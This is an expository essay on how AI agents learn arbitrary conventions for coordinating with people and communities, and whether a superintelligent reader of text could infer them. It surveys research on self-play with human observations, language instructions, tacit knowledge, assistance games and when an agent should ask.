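Signalling now scores about 8.6. If she had seen him take it to mean "dog" instead, the probability that he uses the opposite code would be 0.86, and signalling in that code would score about 7.1. In either case, she should use the code that his response suggests. Before she looks, she can expect to average 8 points instead of 5, so seeing his response is worth 3 points.

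The survey matters more when people agree. If 95% of people take a lit bulb to mean "cat", Alice can signal to a stranger and average 9 points. If she then saw Bob take it to mean "dog", her confidence that he reads it the usual way would fall to 68%, and she should go back to removing the wall. An agent can learn what to expect of a stranger from data about the population, but it needs data about the individual when the population is split.

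### Adding a few observations to self-play

A few observations aren't enough to teach an agent to drive, but they may be enough to show it which side to drive on. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore combined them with self-play. Each agent learns a strategy π that maximises

J(π) + λ Σ log π(a | s)

J(π) is the agent's score in training. The sum covers the recorded observations, each a situation s and the action a that a member of the existing group took there. The sum is highest when the agent would probably have taken the same actions, and the weight λ sets how much it counts.

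Forcing the agents to repeat the recorded actions can create conventions that nobody follows. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. If one of them must always choose A, the other four can settle on B. The fifth would switch to B if it were allowed to.

The test of the method placed a separately trained agent among partners who already had a convention. In the traffic game, 20 observations, two from each of ten cars, were enough for the agent to learn the correct side. It scored nearly as well as if it had trained with the group, while an agent that only imitated the 20 observations drove badly. Twenty observations is far more than the one bit of information needed to specify a side, probably because many of the recorded moves had little to do with which side the car was on.

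In the language game, imitation was enough for the speaker, because the speaker's whole strategy is the code. The listener also has to move to the landmark, and imitation alone did very badly there, even with hundreds of observations. Combining self-play with a relatively small number of observations worked well.

In the third game, two hunters on a grid can each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. A hunter who reaches the stag alone gets nothing. Self-play agents never learned to hunt the stag together, because an agent gains nothing from hunting until its partner has learned to hunt too. When the agents had a moderate number of observations of a partner who hunts, they often learned to hunt. A better planner could have found this strategy from the rules, so in this game the data partly made up for weak planning.

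The method assumes that the group has already settled into a stable convention. All the partners in these tests were programs, and people are less consistent, so learning a convention from them would probably take more observations. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), which builds on this work, argues that starting self-play from a model trained on the observations makes the desired convention more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The agent may still drift away from the convention later, as the Hanabi clones did when they trained without a penalty.

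### What carries over to a new partner or problem

An agent that has learned to work with one partner shouldn't have to start again with the next. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent that keeps what it knows about the task separate from what it knows about each partner. Its neural network has one part for the task and another for each partner i, and it multiplies their outputs to get the probability of each action:

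πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) × gᵢ(a | z)

Here g is the task part, gᵢ is the part for partner i, and z is a summary of the situation s that the task part passes on. During training, a penalty keeps g close to the average of the agent's best replies to all its partners. When only one action is good, the best reply is the same for every partner, so g strongly favours it. When two actions are equally good and half the partners use each, g gives each a probability of one half.

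With a new partner, the agent keeps the task part and starts a new partner part. The task part already encodes which actions are worth trying, so the agent only has to learn which of them the partner uses. Shih and colleagues tested this on a button-matching game, a block-placing task and Hanabi with a single colour. The versions with the penalty generally adapted best, though nearly all the partners were programs.

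Another experiment was about how people carry conventions from one problem to another. In the button game, two people each press one of four buttons and score only if they choose the same good one. Twenty-three pairs had five tries at each of three problems and then moved on to three new ones. When buttons 2 and 4 were good in the first set, 13 pairs succeeded on their first try. When the same two buttons were good in the second set, 22 pairs did. But when buttons 1 and 2 were good in the second set, fewer than half the pairs succeeded on their first try.

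The pairs could have carried over a more general rule, such as choosing the lower-numbered good button. By their fifth try, 16 pairs had settled on that button in both earlier problems that had two good buttons. Yet when the good buttons changed to 1 and 2, only three of those pairs had both members start with button 1. As with the dropped telephone call, people can follow a precedent in more than one way, and they don't always choose the way that looks simplest to an observer.

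Shih and colleagues' model similarly assumes that a partner's choices in different situations are independent. That suits this button game better than it suits H-Group's conventions, where one principle covers many situations. An agent would need to know how widely people apply a convention before it could tell how much it had learned from one example.

### Evidence in words

An agent can sometimes learn a convention from a sentence instead of a record of behaviour. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrated this using a game with five balls, some worth 1 point and the rest worth −1. Alice can see the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who can't see them, then takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table, now worth −1, and Alice speaks again.

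Most people would expect Bob to take the ball that Alice names. But many other codes score just as well, and ordinary training picks one arbitrarily. Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", and had him choose the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + λ log p(a)

Q(h, a) is the score Bob expects from action a after history h. A language model supplies p(a), the probability of that action given the instruction and Alice's latest number.

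In all ten training runs, Bob learned to take the ball that Alice named and to end the game when she repeated a number. The instruction hadn't mentioned ending the game, and the language model couldn't infer when to do it, so that rule came from training. A ball that Bob has already taken is worth −1, so Alice has no reason to name it again unless no good balls are left.

In Hanabi, one instruction told the agent to play the cards that a colour hint touched, and another said the same about number hints. The resulting agents averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points with copies of themselves, so the instruction was choosing between two equally strong conventions. Ten people then played one game with each of three partners:

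| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Agent trained with an instruction the person hadn't seen | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Agent trained with an instruction the person had seen | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Training the agent with an instruction helped only when the person was also told the instruction, so in this test the person learned the agent's convention. Lost games scored zero, and in the other games all three averages were between 19 and 21. With only ten people the figures are rough, but telling people the instruction seems to have helped mainly by preventing misunderstandings that lost the game.

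The reverse, a person telling an agent what to expect, was harder for these agents. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's advice to an agent after training, its score with itself fell and it played hardly any better with partners that followed the instruction. The agent needed information about the convention before it trained. Hu and Sadigh leave adapting during play to future work.

One sentence can replace many observations because the speaker and listener already share a language. These agents got their English from language models trained on human writing, so they needed a great deal of data about people, even though they needed little about Hanabi players.

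### Demonstrations that leave out the code

Examples of good coordination don't always contain the missing convention. Hayler and colleagues added a few examples from three other games to the prompts of four language models before the models played Cat and Dog. The examples showed players building a code over several rounds, choosing a safe option when two codes were equally good, and backing off a bridge when both had stepped onto it.

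Each model played five games in each role with every model, including itself. The average score over all 16 pairings was 3.3 without examples, 4.3 with them, and 5.0 with the handwritten rule against arbitrary codes. The difference between 3.3 and 4.3 could easily be chance, and Hayler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the examples helped.

None of the examples showed what a lit bulb means to anyone, so they contained no information about the code. At most, a model could learn from them to recognise that it didn't know the code and should play safe, and models learned that more reliably from the written rule. A test of whether models can pick up a convention from a few examples would have to show them the partner, or the partner's community, using it.

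### From one partner to a community

People seem to learn about individuals and communities at the same time. *From Partners to Populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which one person repeatedly describes unfamiliar shapes so that another can pick them out. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six rounds, say only "martini".

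In a 1992 experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark, a new listener took over after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, evidently because they didn't expect a stranger to know the short names. In a later study, people in groups of eight communicated through drawings, and each person worked with every other member in turn. At first they started afresh with each new partner, but after several changes they increasingly began with the drawings that had worked before. The evidence is limited because the study had only four such groups.

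Hawkins and colleagues explain both results with a model that has two levels. Let φ be the meanings that the current partner uses, Θ the general pattern in the community, including how much its members differ, and D what has happened with this partner so far. The person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

With a new partner, the person relies on Θ. As D grows, they rely more on what this partner does. What they learn about several partners also changes their view of Θ, and so what they expect of the next stranger. A doctor, for example, can expect nearly everyone to understand "dog" but shouldn't assume that a new patient knows the term "sclerotic aorta".

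A simplified calculation shows why it matters whom the agent has observed. Suppose Alice joins a community with no idea how many of its members take a lit bulb to mean "cat", so that she considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she sees n different members read it as "cat", and nobody makes mistakes, the probability that the next member will too is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If she sees three members follow the convention once each, the probability that a fourth, whom she has never seen play, will follow it is 0.8, so she can signal to them. If she instead sees one member follow it three times, she can signal to that member. For anyone else, the probability is only 0.67 because she has seen just one person's habit, so she should remove the wall.

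The model also gives recent observations more weight, partly because a partner's habits may change. In Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, each observation counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it. Since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5, a record of one partner, however long, can't count for more than five observations at full weight. The right discount would depend on the convention, since the meaning of "dog" changes much more slowly than a pair's private nicknames.

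All this learning depends on feedback. If Alice never finds out how Bob understood her, she can't update her beliefs about him, however long they play.

### Choosing a source

An agent can use data about people in general, a community or its partner, or it can ask. The drawbacks and risks in this table are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Source | What it can settle | Cost | Risk of being outdated | Risk of being intrusive |
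|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in general | Habits that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding long overlaps in conversation | Low for each use, because the same data works almost everywhere | Low | Low |
| Community | Rules that most members follow, such as which side to drive on or which card to discard | Moderate, because each community needs its own records and rare customs need many | Moderate: Sweden changed sides in a day | Low for public behaviour, higher for small or private groups |
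| Individual | Which rule this partner follows when the community is split | Often only a few observations, but the agent may make mistakes while learning and must start again with each partner | High if the partner's habits change or the agent remembers them for years | High, because the agent has to watch someone and keep a record |
| Asking directly | Anything the person knows, can put into words and will answer honestly | One question, though the rules may forbid it, as they do during a game of Hanabi | Low at first, but the answer can go out of date | Usually low, because the person can refuse, but some questions are rude |

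## Whether a superintelligent reader of text would need anything more

An agent that had read everything people have written would already have much of the general and community evidence in that table. If it could also reason far better than any person, it might need no further evidence, or so little that it could get it from a few minutes with people.

### What is already in writing

Many of the conventions in the earlier cases are publicly documented. H-Group publishes its discard rule, traffic codes state which side to drive on, and academic books describe taarof. Current language models predict average American opinion about everyday behaviour better than almost any individual American does. They are much worse at predicting how societies differ, but a better reader might learn more from the same text.

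A strong reasoner could also infer rules that nobody wrote down, because people who follow a rule leave traces of it when they write about other things. Where people drive on the left, for example, the nearest cars come from a pedestrian's right. Suppose characters in stories from such places look to the right before crossing three times as often as characters elsewhere. If the reasoner starts with even odds, one sentence in which a character does this makes it three to one that people drive on the left where the story was written. Five independent sentences from the same place raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243, to one.

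The sociologist Harry Collins is sceptical of large claims for language models, but part of his work supports the view that text could be enough. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that in some senses "language contains practice". Someone who talks with the members of a group for long enough can pass as one of them, even without doing what they do. He and his colleagues test this with imitation games, in which a person from one social group pretends to belong to another. If people can learn that much from talk, a reader may be able to learn a good deal of it from writing. However, Collins doesn't think that learning from the internet is equivalent to growing up among people.

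### A message from the stars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that much can be inferred from little data. In the story, stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit per second, and stop after about six weeks and four million bits. People work out that the bits form a grid, and many come to believe it is a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and people begin to infer the physics of the senders' universe. By the fifth picture, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

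Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He also accepts two limits. An agent can't expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The second limit is the important one for conventions. The pictures reveal the aliens' physics because that physics shaped what they show, but they reveal the aliens' word for "rock" only if somebody in the pictures uses it.

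In the story, people notice thousands of years later that the aliens in the pictures are moving objects around and making signs with their tentacles to teach humans to say "rock". The aliens take another million years to explain how to signal back. People discover the aliens' network protocols for themselves, but only after persuading the aliens to give them internet access. A story can't prove what a superintelligence could do, but even in this one, people learn the arbitrary signs from demonstration or contact.

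The decoders work out one arbitrary choice without help, namely how the senders wrote numbers in binary. They look for the code that makes neighbouring cells of the picture most alike, which is not the obvious one. This works because the senders used the code to make the picture and left a lot of repetition in it. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) points out that compressed data looks random to anyone who doesn't know the method, which would be "near impossible to guess". An agent can therefore sometimes infer a convention, but only from things people made by following it.

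A computational physicist who blogs as titotal (2023) disputes the claim about the apple. The gravitational pull between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. The apples fall side by side instead of towards each other, which on its own looks like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. More footage of the same kind soon stops helping, because frame 21 adds little to the first 20. The post asks readers to reason from pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

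In titotal's reading, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence would find these theories likely, which is stronger than saying it would consider them. The objection about repeated data matters for conventions on either reading. Five copies of the same sentence about a pedestrian count as one piece of evidence, and a million pages unrelated to what a lit bulb means to Bob won't help Alice signal to him.

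### What never reached the page

Some conventions never appear in text. Suppose a couple have agreed that touching an ear at a party means "let's go home", and neither has mentioned it to anyone else. An agent could learn from novels that couples have such signals, and it might list the likely ones. That would help it recognise the signal quickly, but it would still have to see the couple use it.

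Other conventions are too recent or too local to appear in what the agent has read. An office team might have decided last week that a thumbs-up means "I've read this" instead of "I agree". Everything the agent had read would support the older meaning, so more reading could make it more confident of the wrong answer.

What people write can also differ from what they do. A driving manual might permit drivers to flash their headlights only as a warning, while local drivers flash them to let others go first. A strong reader would know that manuals describe how people ought to behave, and might learn the real practice from complaints on a local forum. But it would need some source that reflected the practice, and people have little reason to write about what everyone around them already knows.

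Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a case in which experts relied on more than a paper's text. Collins had sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking their detection method. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists thought the paper looked professional. They still chose not to study it further, because they hadn't heard of the journal or the author and recognised the paper as a familiar sort of attack on relativity.

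Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements mainly through conversation in closed groups, which language models can't join. But some of the physicists' reasons left written traces, such as the author's thin record and the way the journal's contributors cited one another. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" by reading. They also expect models to become able to learn from speech, though they think this would require something like a scientist's ordered training rather than whatever conversation was available. Their objection is mostly about what models have access to, which could change.

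### Skills that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's work on the subject, quotes Polanyi's example that we can pick out one face among a million but usually can't explain how. If people can't explain a skill, a reader may not be able to learn it from their writing.

In the 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. American laboratories had already built it, and written instructions were available, but everyone who succeeded had also talked to people who knew how to build it.

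According to Collins and Thorne, one detail missing from the instructions was that the wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long. Laboratories with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, and newcomers who copied them succeeded, sometimes without knowing why.

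This is good evidence that written instructions can omit something essential, but not much evidence about conventions. A short wire works better because it has less inductance, which means it opposes sudden changes in current less. A planner that understood the circuit could have worked that out from the diagram.

Much the same is true of balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for it that no human could use while riding, but Collins thinks a robot with fast reactions might. Knowledge Problem (2010), an economics blog, quotes Collins's explanation that riding in traffic also takes "collective tacit knowledge", which belongs to a society rather than to any one person. Collins gives language as another example, because its speakers keep changing it together.

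Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which a soldier can perform with the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to suit the occasion. A gesture that works as a greeting in one setting might seem joking, hostile, mad or foreign in another. Someone who has read thousands of novels will know a great many greetings and when people use them, so even this knowledge is partly available in text. But people keep adjusting such habits among themselves, and a reader learns about the changes only when somebody writes about them.

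### Replaying history

A superintelligence might try to work out a convention by simulating how it arose. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, in which an agent with unlimited computing power simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those that contain an Earth where the stars flicker as observed.

Suppose an agent simulates the history of a village 1,000 times, and the villagers end up driving on the right in 600 runs and on the left in 400. If the agent knows nothing else about the village, it should be 60% confident that they drive on the right, even though the villagers in every run are certain which side they use. A million runs would let the agent measure the 60% more precisely but bring it no closer to knowing which side the actual villagers use. That depended on a chance event, such as which way the first two carts swerved, and even a perfect model of human psychology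 doesn't include that event.

The agent can discard simulation runs that conflict with what it knows about the real village, and with enough facts only one answer may remain. But facts can also suggest the wrong answer. Before 1967, Swedes drove on the left, even though most of their cars had the steering wheel on the left and the neighbouring countries drove on the right. A photograph of a busy Swedish street would have been more useful than better simulations.

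### Adapting to whoever turns up

The agent may not need to know the convention beforehand. When Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind Carroll's Overcooked study, discussed that work in an online forum in 2019, a commenter suggested that a good strategy might be to adapt to any player rather than learn about humans at all. An agent powerful enough to weigh every hypothesis by its simplicity would make only a few mistakes.

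There is a proof behind this idea. Suppose that the partner follows a fixed strategy and that the agent starts by giving it a share w of its belief. At each step, the agent predicts whatever strategies with the most remaining belief between them would do, and then discards every strategy that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining belief, but the true strategy always survives. After m mistakes,

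w ≤ (1/2)ᵐ, so m ≤ log₂(1/w)

If w is one quarter, the agent makes at most two mistakes. If w is one in a million, it could make 19.

The reply to the commenter was that the more kinds of partner an agent must be ready for, the less it can coordinate with them. An agent that has to choose the same word as a person, "heads" or "tails", can probably do it, but with an arbitrary partner it can't expect to do better than chance. Of Schelling's 42 respondents, 36 chose heads. An agent that knew this would match about 86% of them on the first try, while one equally prepared for any kind of mind would match half.

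In the proof, considering more kinds of partner usually means assigning each one a lower probability, so the agent may make more mistakes before it finds the right one. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake, since pressing nineteen wrong buttons may be harmless but swerving the wrong way once can be serious. The proof also assumes that the partner's strategy doesn't change. If both agents are trying to adapt, they can repeatedly fail to coordinate.

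The person replying also objected that an agent which updates on what a person does is learning about humans. The commenter then narrowed the suggestion to training without human data, and the two came close to agreeing. Future systems might well adapt to whatever is around them, but by then they would probably have a good concept of a human anyway. An agent that had read everything would have that concept from the start, so it would begin with a larger w for the strategies people actually use.

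The commenter's remaining worry was that an agent that only adapts might never distinguish people from their surroundings, and might conclude that wifi and wheels are parts of a human. It could still coordinate with people, but it would be a poor judge of what they wanted.

### Trying to help and knowing how

An agent can want to help and still get a convention wrong. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An AI that buys apples because it thinks the person likes them, when they prefer oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Learning more about the person would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano grants that broader definitions are defensible. By his definition, an agent that rings back when it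 should have waited has no fault in its motives.

The same point holds in assistance games, a mathematical model in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot has to infer the goal from what the person does, and the person has a reason to make it clear. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) explains that the best pair of strategies for any such game can be computed if both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before it starts, but that neither assumption is safe with people.

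Researchers simulated a kitchen in which a robot assumes that a person is trying to inform it through their actions, and the person considers what the robot will infer. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. Salad needs chopped spinach and soup doesn't, so when the person waits instead of adding spinach, the robot infers that they want soup. With four possible recipes and a simulated person who sometimes made mistakes, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time. When the robot didn't make that assumption and the person ignored what it might infer, they succeeded 46% of the time.

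Waiting is informative here because someone who wanted salad would have had something better to do. No convention is involved, and planning is enough. Fisac and colleagues give another example in which it isn't. The person presses a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object:

| | Robot fetches the same colour | Robot fetches the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Person presses the colour they want** | Right object | Wrong object |
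| **Person presses the other colour** | Wrong object | Right object |

Two joint plans are equally good, and sharing the goal doesn't help the players choose between them. If they follow different plans, the robot will bring the wrong object every time. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the matching colours because that pairing stands out, and think that robots will need to take such preferences into account. A robot that had read widely could already predict this preference, but it wouldn't be able to tell if the person's household had wired the buttons the other way round and got used to it.

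### Asking, and acting without an answer

The obvious remedy is to ask. Christiano thinks an aligned agent should decide whether to ask by considering how much the decision matters, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

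(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the person wants apples, and a mistake would mean another 20-minute trip to the shop. Guessing would waste two minutes on average, so asking is worthwhile if it is less trouble than that. If the person might be allergic to apples, a mistake could be much worse, and the agent should almost certainly ask.

How disruptive a question is depends partly on convention too. Christiano notes that an aligned agent may not understand when it is all right to interrupt, and so may fail to ask when it should. It can't ask permission first, because that would also be an interruption. Text would help it judge familiar occasions such as funerals, but would help less with a particular person's moods.

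When the agent can't ask, it can look for useful work that doesn't depend on the answer. In Fisac's kitchen, soup and salad both need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The robot can start on those and leave the spinach until it has seen more of what the person does. Alice does something similar in Cat and Dog when she removes the wall, but she gives up half of the best possible score by doing so.

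Sometimes it is impossible either to ask or to play safe. When a call drops, A and B can't ask each other who should ring back, and neither ringing nor waiting is safe. The strangers who have to meet in New York can't call each other either, and no meeting place is a safe choice because the other person may be somewhere else. In conversation, even hesitating can be taken as reluctance. In Hanabi, the rules forbid Bob to ask whether Alice's hint was a finesse, and if he plays safe by doing nothing, Cathy may play her card too early.

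An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule beforehand. People do this on a bad phone line when they say, "If we get cut off, I'll ring you back." The speaker uses planning to foresee that the line may fail and that they will then need a rule, and the other person only has to agree to the one proposed.
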